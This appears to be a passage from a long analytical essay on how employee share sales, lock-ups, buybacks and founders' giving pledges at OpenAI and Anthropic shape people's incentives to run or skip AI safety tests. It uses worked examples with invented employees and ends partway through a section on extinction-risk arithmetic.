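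Others feared that OpenAI would fall apart. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had supported the dismissal but changed sides within three days. When asked why under oath, he said he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". He also owned about $4 billion of vested equity. Money alone could explain his change of mind, but not his original vote, which put that fortune at risk. It is hard to say more about his motives, because anyone with a large stake in a company has a financial reason to fear its collapse.

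The amounts suggest that staff wanted to save the value of all their equity, not just the sale. The sale was for about $1 billion, or perhaps somewhat more. While Microsoft was discussing hiring OpenAI's staff, Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that paying them for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The $25 billion figure averages about $32 million each for 770 people, compared with $1.3 million each from the sale.

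Many of the signatories probably couldn't have sold anyway. OpenAI had about 400 employees when it completed its previous sale in the spring of 2023, so at least 370 of the 770 employees had joined since then. Even if everyone who didn't sign was a newcomer, about 300 newcomers signed. If OpenAI applied the same two-year rule as in later sales, none of those newcomers could have sold. They still had reason to worry about the price, since it affected what their own units might eventually be worth.

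The letter is therefore weak evidence that the chance to sell early made staff short-sighted. An employee who had to hold her units for ten years would have had at least as much reason to stop the company from collapsing. The letter is better evidence that staff with a lot of equity can defeat a board that tries to put something else ahead of the company's value. OpenAI had allowed only directors without a financial stake to decide on conflicts between money and mission. Three outside directors helped to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff.

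The threat worked partly because Microsoft was ready to hire everyone. Microsoft might also have paid staff for the units they gave up, though it is unclear how many staff knew that. If they had been sure of being paid, they would have lost little money by following Altman to Microsoft, so they would have had less financial reason to insist on his return to OpenAI.

### Pay in 2025 and the end of the cliff

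OpenAI grew to roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 and paid them an average of about $1.5 million each in stock that year. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that no big technology start-up had paid so much. The next highest was Google, which paid about a sixth as much, adjusted for inflation, before its 2004 listing. OpenAI's stock pay came to 46.2% of its revenue.

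The average seller in October 2025 received about $11 million, or more than seven years of stock pay at that rate. Many sellers had received their units when OpenAI was worth a small fraction of $500 billion. Someone who joins at an $852 billion valuation can't reasonably expect the same growth, so how tempted she is to sell early may depend more on how risky she thinks the company is.

New OpenAI staff now start to own their shares sooner. In April 2025 the company cut the cliff, the wait before an employee's first shares vest, from the usual 12 months to six, and in December it told staff it was removing the cliff altogether. Fidji Simo, then head of applications, said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage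 risk-taking* reports that under the old rule, staff worried the company might lay them off before their first shares vested.

Simo presumably meant ambitious projects that might fail, but objecting to a release is also a risk for someone new. Marek, the invented researcher, has a $4 million grant that vests monthly over four years. If his managers dismissed him after five months for being difficult about safety, he would leave with nothing under either cliff. Without a cliff, he would keep shares worth about $417,000. That could make him more willing to speak up, but also quicker to leave if another company offered him more.

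Competition for staff is another likely reason for the change. Elon Musk's company xAI had shortened its waiting period that summer. Walker saw OpenAI's decision as a move against rival labs and did not expect most start-ups to copy it. Marek still couldn't sell any of his shares in his first month. If OpenAI keeps its two-year rule for sales, removing the cliff lets new staff own shares sooner but not sell them sooner.

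### A buyback while the listing waits

OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing in June 2026. By August it was leaning towards listing in 2027, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing in 2026 at a lower valuation and waiting for a better market, and he had refused to accept a valuation below $1 trillion. OpenAI was still private in early December 2026.

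In the meantime, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff. Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier sales, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and started preparing the sale soon afterwards. The buyback equaled about 6% of that money and nearly twice the $3.7 billion in cash the company used in the first quarter.

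A company knows more about its own safety work than any outside investor, so in principle it could pay less for its shares to account for the risk of skipped tests. There is little sign that OpenAI did. The price matched the valuation from March, and a company that buys shares to keep its staff happy has an obvious reason not to seek a lower price.

Suppose skipped tests made the shares worth 3% less than the buyback price. The sellers would have received $210 million too much, at the expense of everyone who kept their shares. That includes the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a 15-year warrant, and any employees who chose to wait.

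The sale may also have eased the pressure on OpenAI to go public. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data firm Caplight, told The Information that companies feel a lot of pressure to let staff sell once they have held vested shares for a while. OpenAI could satisfy some of its staff by buying their shares itself, and keep waiting for a higher price before going public.

That wait has mixed effects on time horizons. Staff who can't sell until 2027 still have a financial stake in what happens before then. But a $1 trillion valuation target gives them and their managers a reason to favour whatever raises the valuation by the listing date, such as an early launch.

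When OpenAI lists, some staff will probably have to sell shares. The company now gives newer staff restricted stock units, and Aspiriant warns that holders may owe income tax when the units become sellable, and that the company often sells some of the shares to cover it. If a third of an employee's units went on tax, a lock-up might stop her from selling the other two thirds for several months.

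## Anthropic: employee share sales and the 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, before OpenAI. Its staff had already been able to sell shares in a 2025 buyback and an early 2026 tender offer. In the tender offer, they sold fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. That might mean they cared about the company's long-term future, or only that they expected a better price at the listing.

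### A buyback with tight limits

In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, according to McKay's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. The price was $56.09 a share, the same as investors had paid that March.

The 20% limit applied to people with up to $10 million of shares, and the $2 million cap applied to anyone with more. An employee with $5 million of shares could sell $1 million, while one with $40 million could sell only $2 million, or 5%. OpenAI capped sales only by dollar amount, so some of its staff could sell everything. At Anthropic nobody could sell more than a fifth of their shares, well below the third that Ines would have to sell before the extra safety test stopped being worth the money to her.

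The buyback was also small. Anthropic had 300 employees at the end of 2023, so at most about 300 current staff can have had two years' service. If all of them had sold the maximum, they would have received $600 million.

### Why staff held back in 2026

By February 2026 Anthropic was planning a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion, nearly six times the buyback valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Investors reportedly wanted up to $6 billion of shares, but staff sold less than that.

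The shortfall alone doesn't prove that anyone turned down a chance to sell. Under the 2025 limits, 300 people could have sold at most $600 million of shares, a tenth of what investors wanted. Anthropic presumably raised the limits, since investors would hardly have set aside $6 billion otherwise. A better measure of reluctance would be how much staff sold as a fraction of what the rules allowed.

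Staff who could have sold more shares chose to keep more of their money at risk. If an employee keeps $2 million of shares that she could have sold, and an accident then destroys 60% of Anthropic's value, keeping them has cost her $1.2 million, whatever her reason for doing so.

But her motive does affect how long she keeps them. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that Anthropic lists within a year at twice the tender price, and a 40% chance that the shares lose half their value. On average, her $2 million in shares would be worth $2.8 million. That gives her a good financial reason to wait, even if she doesn't care what happens to Anthropic after it lists.

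Anyone who kept their shares from the tender to the listing made a large profit. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). At the listing price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting the shares that staff options and other awards would create. The share price rose by a smaller percentage than the valuation because Anthropic issued new shares between the tender and the listing.

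These two motives have very different implications for safety. Suppose Rosa sells 20% of her shares in the tender and keeps the rest for ten years, while Tom sells nothing in the tender but plans to sell 45% soon after the listing. In February Tom looks more committed. Suppose they both then advise on a release that summer. Rosa has already sold, so that sale can't bias her advice, and she would bear the full loss from a later accident on all her remaining shares. Tom would bear only 55% of the loss on his, unless buyers had noticed the risk and paid him less. He also has more to gain from a popular launch just before the listing.

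Some staff may also have kept their shares for tax reasons. Americans generally pay a lower tax rate on gains from shares held for more than a year, so people who recently exercised options have a reason to wait. Others may worry that selling would look disloyal, since the company knows who sells in a tender offer.

Anthropic could learn more by following the same people through the listing. Those who were waiting for a higher price should sell a large part of their holdings once the lock-up allows it. People with a long-run commitment should sell less, though probably not nothing, because someone whose $10 million of shares has grown to $30 million has more reason to diversify. It would also help to compare employees who sold in the tender with those who didn't but had similar jobs and holdings.

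It would also help to know how staff expected the share price to change at the time. Keeping shares that they expected to double in value would be weak evidence of commitment, much weaker than keeping shares from which they expected no gain.

The clearest test would be to offer staff a few extra shares in return for a promise not to sell any for ten years. Tom would refuse because he had been waiting to sell, while Rosa would accept because she meant to hold her shares that long anyway.

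Even clear proof of commitment would cover only a small part of today's workforce. If Anthropic kept its two-year rule for the tender, the eligible staff had joined by early 2024, when the company had roughly 300 employees. By September 30, 2026, it had about 5,300. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so they may have been unusually reluctant to sell. Most employees who joined later probably had their first chance to sell at the listing.

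### Who can sell, and when

In August 2026 Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the listing and was considering longer lock-ups than usual afterwards, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Neither SpaceX nor Cerebras had let existing shareholders sell in its listing that year.

In the end only the seven co-founders sold. Each sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Their total of 23,648,646 shares is the same number that existing holders sold, according to the terms Anthropic (2026) published.

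The founders seem to have decided how much money to take out rather than what fraction of their shares to sell. At $74, the middle of the price range Anthropic proposed on November 10, each founder's planned sale would have brought in $250 million. That was only about 1.4% of the holdings of Dario Amodei, the chief executive. If Ines had planned to sell 1.4% of her shares, her net gain from the extra safety test would have fallen from $7,200 to about $6,900, so this sale can have done very little to shorten the founders' horizons.

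Other insiders could not sell in the offering, but they could sell on the market as soon as trading began. The table shows the maximum percentage of its holdings that each group could have sold by each date. The last column gives the maximum number of shares newly released across all groups, based on MarketWatch's figures.

| Date | Founders | Other staff, leavers and directors | Larger investors | Newly released shares |
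|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | 1.4%, in the offering | 10% | None | 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | 1.4% | 10% | 1.8% | 303 million |
| January 5, January 19 and February 2, 2027 | 1.4% | 10% | More, in stages | 1.01 billion in total |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.4% | 45% | More, in stages | 1.7 billion |
| About mid-May 2027 | About 30% | 45% or more | More, in stages | Depends on earnings dates |
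| Over the following months | The rest, in stages | The rest, in stages | The rest, in stages | The remainder |

Staff will probably account for most of the shares released after the annual results. If 315 million shares are 10% of the group's holdings, the group has about 3.15 billion shares and rights to shares. Another 35% of that is about 1.1 billion, or roughly two thirds of the 1.7 billion due for release.

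Anthropic's lock-up lets staff start selling sooner than the traditional 180-day lock-up, but they must wait longer before they can sell everything. If the annual results come three months after the listing, and the last 55% of staff holdings becomes available evenly over the following nine months, the average wait to sell a share would be about five months, slightly less than under the traditional rule.

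Someone who sold her full 10% on the first day still has 90% of her original holding when she makes a safety decision in December 2026. After the results she can sell another 35% of the original holding, which is 39% of what she has left. That is above the one-third level at which Ines's test stopped being profitable. A founder who sells the permitted 29% of his remaining shares in May stays just below that level.

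But the accident in Ines's example is four years away, and the lock-up will end for everyone long before then. For harms that take years to arrive, the lock-up's terms matter much less than how much people choose to sell.

The lock-up could matter more for decisions made just before the annual results. Staff who plan to sell will want the results, and any other news at the time, to push up the price. Novaknown reports that Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Spending $100 million less on safety testing would have reduced that loss by about 18%. But investors who value a company at more than $1 trillion probably care far more about its growth than about one quarter's loss. So staff who want a high price are more likely to be tempted to launch early than to cut the testing budget.

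Anthropic considered requiring rank-and-file staff to sell through preset trading plans, according to The Standard. An employee with such a plan fixes the dates or prices of her sales in advance. If she later learned privately that a model had failed a safety test, she couldn't rush to sell extra shares before the public found out. A plan that spread her sales over many months would also give her less reason to care about the price on any one day. But if she still sold all her shares within a year or two, the plan wouldn't lengthen her time horizon much.

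### Rich staff and reasons to stay

The average staff holding of about $44 million is probably far more than the typical employee has. The investment firm Hill estimated that 598 non-founder employees had at least $100 million each (Fore, 2026, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*) and that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). With 5,300 employees, this suggests that the median employee had around $10 million. If the percentage limits apply to her individually and the price stays at $83, she could sell $1 million of shares on the first day and another $3.5 million after the results.

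Many employees hold options rather than shares. Options can encourage risk-taking, because the holder gains from every rise in the share price but can't lose more than the option is worth. This hardly applies to most of Anthropic's options, which let staff buy shares for $2.91 on average, according to Cameron. If an accident cut the share price by 60% from $83, an option at that average price would lose 62% of its value, so its holder is about as exposed to a disaster as a shareholder. A recent recruit whose options let them buy shares at close to the current price has much less to lose from a fall and may be more willing to take risks.

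Companies preparing to list often warn investors that newly rich staff may leave, and Palazzolo raised the question on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* The lock-up gives people little reason to stay, because it covers former employees too, but unvested shares give them a much better one. American chief executives became much more likely to leave when their companies let their equity vest early. Before the listing, Anthropic's staff held restricted stock units worth roughly $85 billion at $83 a share, and they would normally forfeit any unvested units if they resigned.

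Staff may also want to keep their say in how Anthropic is run, and they should be able to do so even if they sell their ordinary shares. According to the company's registration statement, employees other than the founders receive a separate class of shares that carries votes on certain limited matters but no claim on profits.

That influence could work for or against safety. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect most of its board. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat directors who had no money at stake. Anthropic's staff, who hold equity worth about $232 billion at the listing price, may be able to help overrule the trust by voting.

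Anthropic has tried to recruit people who would stay without the money. In August 2026 it was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Amodei had reportedly worried that AI workers were putting money ahead of the mission. The question may start a useful conversation, but candidates can easily guess which answer the company wants, so what they do with their shares after joining is better evidence of their motives.

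### The first two weeks

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and had fallen to $81.91 by the close on November 24. By December 2 they were back at $111.78, according to Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, a Korean analysis of the listing. An employee who sold at the opening price would have been better off on November 24 than a colleague who kept her shares, but that advantage would have disappeared by December 2.

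It is hard to tell how many staff sold, because ordinary employees don't have to report their trades publicly. It is also hard to infer from trading volume. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, so even if staff had sold all 315 million of theirs, those sales would have been little more than a third of the total.

Officers and directors do report their trades, and by November 26 none of the eight had reported selling on the market. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought about $5 million of shares at the offering price. The lack of sales is weak evidence that the eight have long time horizons, because at least two of them are founders, who weren't yet allowed to sell on the market, and the others may have wanted to avoid the headlines that a first-day sale would bring.

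There was no sign of a staff exodus by early December. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. But he had left in September, so his departure can't have resulted from staff becoming free to sell shares on the market.

Former employees and others close to the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. If it did struggle, the listing may not be the cause, since Anthropic had already grown from 300 employees to more than 5,000 in under three years.

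A change in safety policy since the listing would be hard to interpret for a similar reason. Before its shares started trading, Anthropic would probably have already planned any policy it announced in late November. Listing also gives a company new legal duties to its investors, so its lawyers might rewrite a public commitment even if nobody's attitude to safety had changed.

A few weeks of trading provide very little evidence. Staff have been able to sell at most a tenth of their holdings, and anyone thinking of resigning may prefer to wait until their next shares vest. The release after the 2026 results will be a better test. If the people who kept their shares at a $350 billion valuation then sell nearly everything they can, they were probably waiting for a higher price. If they keep most of what they could sell, commitment becomes a more plausible explanation, although some may expect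 the shares to rise further.

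## What the leaders own, and what founders and staff have pledged to give away

Chief executives and founders can overrule staff who argue for more testing, so their stakes matter more than the average employee's. Sam Altman owns almost none of OpenAI, while each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about $20 billion of shares and has pledged to give most of them away.

| Leader | Financial stake | Control |
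|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No direct equity | Chief executive, under a nonprofit that controls the company |
| Seven co-founders, Anthropic | About 240 million shares each | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote between them |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Any shares he holds in Google's parent company, Alphabet | Runs the lab as an Alphabet employee |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | A large shareholding | A majority of the votes |

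The press reported in February 2026 that Altman held no OpenAI equity, and he confirmed it in an interview Vanity Fair published in October. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, a start-up investor. If his co-founder Ilya Sutskever has kept the roughly $4 billion of vested equity he had in November 2023, it is probably worth several times as much now, because OpenAI's valuation has since risen about tenfold.

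*Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders each own between 237 and 241 million shares after the listing. Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, may own slightly fewer, about 228 million, based on the pre-listing holdings in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the December 2 price, a typical founder's stake was worth nearly $27 billion.

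Hassabis's position is different because Alphabet has many other businesses. Suppose Google DeepMind's models account for a fifth of Alphabet's value, and an accident destroys 60% of that fifth. Alphabet's shares would fall by only 12%. But the loss from delaying a model would shrink in the same proportion, so his shares give him less reason to rush as well as less reason to be careful. Google also owns 13.4% of Anthropic's outstanding stock (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so Alphabet's shareholders gain something even if Anthropic beats Google DeepMind.

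Zuckerberg holds super-voting shares, which carry extra votes, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions. He would eventually lose control of Meta if he kept selling them. Unlike Anthropic's founders, he therefore has a reason to stay invested for the long run that is unrelated to safety.

### What a pledge does to a founder's incentives

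Dario Amodei described the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay. He worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Each founder has promised 80% of their personal equity to philanthropic causes. At the listing price, the pledges are worth $112 billion, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

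The pledges aren't binding. Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients (Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

Suppose a founder with $20 billion of shares plans to keep his promise to give away 80% of them. A 10% rise in the share price would make him $400 million richer instead of $2 billion, but the other $1.6 billion would go to causes he chose. A second $10 billion would probably add little to his own life, whereas a malaria charity could spend it on bed nets. If he cares a lot about those causes, he may want a high share price more than he would if he planned to keep everything.

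Wanting a high share price doesn't make him short-sighted, as long as he wants it to stay high. His time horizon depends on when the charities sell the shares he gives them.

For example, suppose he is in charge of Ines's release, where the extra testing cost 2% of the share price and avoided an expected loss of 3% from an accident four years later. He keeps his own 20% throughout, and buyers don't notice whether he ran the tests.

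| What the founder counts | Cost of testing | Expected loss avoided | Net result of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shares he keeps | $80 million | $120 million | +$40 million |
| All the shares, if charities hold theirs for over four years | $400 million | $600 million | +$200 million |
| All the shares, if charities sell theirs before the accident could happen | $400 million | $120 million | −$280 million |

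The last row shows that if the charities sell early, a founder who cares only about his own money has a financial reason to run the tests, but one who cares equally about his charities' money has a reason to skip them. He would have more reason to skip them than to run them if he valued a dollar given away at more than an eighth of a dollar kept.

These figures leave out an accident's victims, and someone who gives away $16 billion presumably cares about them too. They are also based on the assumption that buyers don't see the risk. Still, they show that giving wealth away doesn't prevent the problem of early selling, because giving shares to a charity that sells them immediately has much the same effect on a founder's horizon as selling them himself and donating the cash.

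He could avoid this by asking the charities to keep the shares for years, but they would then have a great deal of money in one volatile stock, and people who need help now would have to wait. Canelakes points out that donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities over time, have no annual payout requirement. Critics of philanthropy often see that as a fault. It would lengthen the founder's horizon only if the fund kept the shares, because a fund that sells them on the first day and holds the cash has no shares left to lose value in an accident.

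Dario Amodei has started to act on the founders' pledge. About 4.6 million shares he used to own, worth some $380 million at the listing price, are now in donor-advised funds (Lichtenberg). That is about 2% of what he had. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* collected opinions from people who study philanthropy on whether the founders will follow through. David Callahan, who edits a philanthropy publication, said the very rich often give little at first, but he expected Anthropic's founders to keep their promise eventually. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the effective altruism movement, warned that people's values drift. We won't learn much until late 2027 because the lock-up lasts up to a year.

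Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares to start a company-owned fund, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could next add shares at $124.50 a share, 11% above the price on December 2. A 2% stake would then be worth roughly $45 billion.

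Directors who believe in the fund therefore have a reason to want the share price above that level. The strength of that reason depends on details such as whether the price has to stay there. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the milestones.

### Keeping control with 2% of the shares

At most companies, founders who give away 80% of their shares also give up most of their votes. Anthropic's founders could fulfil their 80% pledge and keep their say, because their control comes from one special share that belongs to a company they own together. Sataua explains that each founder stays in that company by keeping at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares he or she held at the listing. After giving away 80%, each would still have 20%, ten times the minimum.

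For a typical founder, 2% is just under 5 million shares, worth about $400 million at the listing price. If all seven founders reduced their holdings to the minimum, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic but still cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Any four of the seven decide how the special share votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026).

The special share doesn't give them complete control, because the general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four (Zinner). Mowshowitz still expects the founders to run the company largely as they like until enough of them have left, and then expects the trust to take over.

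A founder who kept control with only the minimum stake would have only a small financial reason to run the extra safety test. The test would cost him about $8 million and save him an expected $12 million, and a net gain of $4 million probably wouldn't sway someone who controls a trillion-dollar company. He would decide on other grounds, such as what he thinks is right or whether he wants to stay in charge.

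One advantage of the rule over Zuckerberg's arrangement is that a founder can diversify, or give money away soon, without handing the company to outside shareholders who might care less about safety. The disadvantage is that the founders could make a bad decision for the company and bear almost none of the financial loss, while the other shareholders would have little power to stop them.

The founders' control could also outlast their careers. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the filing lets them confidentially name ranked successors. Someone who expects to choose a successor may look further ahead than someone who expects to lose all influence on leaving. But because the names are confidential, outsiders can't judge how careful the successors would be.

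Mann, the missing founder of that title, has been at Anthropic since it began. He may well own a large stake, which the filing doesn't disclose, but he has no say in how the special share is voted, which puts him in the opposite position to a founder who has given nearly everything away.

### Staff donations and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating shares, which the company matches with shares of its own. It gives three shares for every one that longer-serving employees pledge, but has reduced the match to one for one for newer staff (Canelakes). TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock at $95 a share, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. If those are the only two rates, about two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the three-for-one match.

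The match equals about 3% of the company, and the other shareholders bear the cost. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes how this cost appeared in the financial figures Anthropic showed prospective investors.

A match also gives donors a bigger stake in the share price. Suppose Rosa, the employee who planned to hold her Anthropic shares for ten years, has $10 million of them and pledges half at the three-for-one rate. Her causes will receive $20 million of stock, and she keeps $5 million. A 10% rise in the share price would then be worth $500,000 to her and $2 million to her causes, compared with $1 million to her without the programme. If she cares about both equally, the programme has made the share price two and a half times as important to her, or one and a half times at the newer rate.

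Before Rosa pledged anything, an extra safety test would have left her $100,000 better off. As with the founders, how her pledge changes this depends on when the charities sell. If they hold their shares for as long as she does, she has two and a half times as much reason to want the test as she had before. If they sell before the accident could happen, the test costs Rosa and her causes $500,000 and saves them only $150,000.

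I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, because few people value a charity's money exactly as they value their own. But staff who qualify for the higher match have been there longer and are more likely to have a say in safety decisions.

Most of the money can't yet be sold or given away, because the lock-up limits gifts as well as sales (Canelakes). Until it ends, the donors and their future beneficiaries all stand to gain or lose depending on how the company does.

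OpenAI's staff have had less freedom to give. Because the company is still private, they have had to wait for it to open donation rounds, which it has delayed. A delay has the same mixed effect as a lock-up, because the charity can't spend the money but the donor still has a stake in the company's future. It also leaves OpenAI in control of something its staff care about, so an employee who hopes to fund a charity next year might hesitate to annoy the people who decide whether she can.

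### Safety groups that depend on a lab's shares

Some of this money will probably go to organisations that check whether AI companies are being careful. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommended that companies commission independent reviews, and required that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, wrote that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviews (Transformer).

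A safety group that reviews Anthropic and is funded by its employees would have a financial interest in the company, but its dependence on the donors' goodwill would be a far bigger problem than its exposure to the share price. If the group had a budget of $20 million, half of it from employees who each donated a fixed number of shares a year, a critical report that knocked 5% off the share price would lose it $500,000. That is 2.5% of its budget, which most organisations could absorb. If the report annoyed the donors so much that they stopped giving, the group would lose $10 million.

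Donors can also shape the field without pressuring anyone. If they fund groups whose outlook they share, those groups grow and hire, while harsher critics stay small. One commenter on an effective altruism forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer said organisations such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, were unlikely to get much of the money. Most of the donations that could test these predictions haven't happened yet.

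METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, three research groups, had published no policy on donations from the companies' staff.

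A group that turns down every gift from AI company staff may end up depending on a single funder whose views are close to the staff's anyway. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, already provides so much of the funding for AI safety that it has publicly asked for other donors to correct its blind spots. (Transformer, which reported this, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.)

Gifts that a group can't lose would help. If donors paid for five years of work in advance, a critical report in year two wouldn't put the budget at risk until year six. The donors could also sell the shares first and give cash, so that the group had no stake in the share price. That would remove the reviewer's conflict of interest, but the donors would again have a reason to want a high price on the day of the sale.

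### Leaders with little money at stake

If we drew up Ines's table for Altman, almost every number would be zero. He gains almost no money from skipping a safety test and loses almost none from an accident, however long he stays. The argument about early selling therefore doesn't apply to him, and we have to look to his other motives to explain what he does.

He has described some of his motives. When Vanity Fair asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true" than money. He also talked about having the most interesting and impactful job in the world and leaving a mark. He said OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price and was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could (Dina). This is weak evidence, because people rarely give a magazine a full account of their motives and Vanity Fair's parent company has a content deal with OpenAI, though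 he could have given a more flattering answer.

A desire for power can lengthen or shorten a person's time horizon. Someone who hopes to run OpenAI for another twenty years has a lot to lose from an accident in the next few. But if he thinks one company will soon pull permanently ahead, he could lose his influence for good by falling behind this year, and three months of testing would look very risky. He may also doubt that he will keep the job for that long, since he has already been dismissed once.

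Wanting to leave a mark seems more likely to make him careful, because an accident could damage an executive's place in history even after he has sold his shares. But it could also make him rush, since people also remember whoever built something first.

Leaders' beliefs about rivals may matter more than what they own or have pledged to give away. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up AI development, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A leader who believes this and thinks the competitors are less careful would want to move fast whether he owned $20 billion of shares or none.

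Comparing OpenAI's safety record with Anthropic's tells us very little about how leaders' ownership affects safety, because there are so few companies to compare. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company with a stronger emphasis on safety, so they would probably have run it differently even without any shares.

Altman now regrets having no equity, which he called a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people don't think about the world that way. He has a point, since an executive's motives are easier to predict when they include an ordinary desire for money. If OpenAI does grant him shares before it lists, the terms will matter more than the amount. Shares he couldn't sell for ten years would give him a financial reason to avoid an accident in year four, while shares that vested when the company reached a $1 trillion valuation would give him a reason to hurry.

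## Shareholdings and extinction risk: the arithmetic

Whether owning shares changes an executive's incentive to prevent human extinction depends on what she values besides money. A common-sense reply to worries about share pay is that nobody can enjoy a fortune after extinction, so an executive who thinks AI could kill everyone has every reason to prevent it, whether she owns $20 billion of shares or none.

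Lena, an invented founder, has $20 billion, all of it in shares of an AI company worth $1 trillion. Each of Anthropic's co-founders held a stake of roughly this size at the listing. She is considering a safety measure that would lower the company's value by 1% and cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 2% to 1.9%.

If Lena counts only her wealth, she refuses the measure, because it costs her more than it is worth to her. The cost is $200 million. Extinction would make her $20 billion worthless, so reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $20 million to her.

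Suppose she had sold some of her shares before deciding on the measure. Cash is as worthless as shares if everyone is dead, so the benefit is still $20 million. But the measure lowers only the value of her shares, so it costs her less if she holds fewer. It costs her $100 million if shares make up half her fortune. If they make up less than 10%, it costs her less than the $20 million benefit, and she accepts. Selling early can therefore favour safety when the risk is extinction.

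By the same logic, an outside investor with 2% of her savings in Lena's company would lose 0.02% of those savings and gain 0.1%. She should want the measure even though Lena doesn't, but she has no say in it.

Only money that Lena hasn't yet spent counts towards the benefit. If she expected to spend half her fortune before the danger arrived, preventing extinction would protect only $10 million in expected wealth, and she would accept only if less than 5% of her fortune were in shares. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that this problem is general. In its model, people who expect extinction become more impatient because they may not live to enjoy anything they put off, so they have less reason to give something up now to prevent extinction.

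Lena refuses because the measure reduces the risk too little to justify its cost. Even with all her money in shares, she would accept a measure that cost 1% and cut extinction risk by more than one percentage point. Self-interest can therefore be enough reason to accept a safety measure when the danger is large. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for two competing companies that care only about profit, which a disaster would end for both. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies can hold back without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

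### When the accident destroys only the company

Suppose a different measure also costs 1% of the company's value, but takes three percentage points off the chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company without harming the rest of the world. The table compares the two measures, assuming that buyers of Lena's shares don't notice whether she adopted either.

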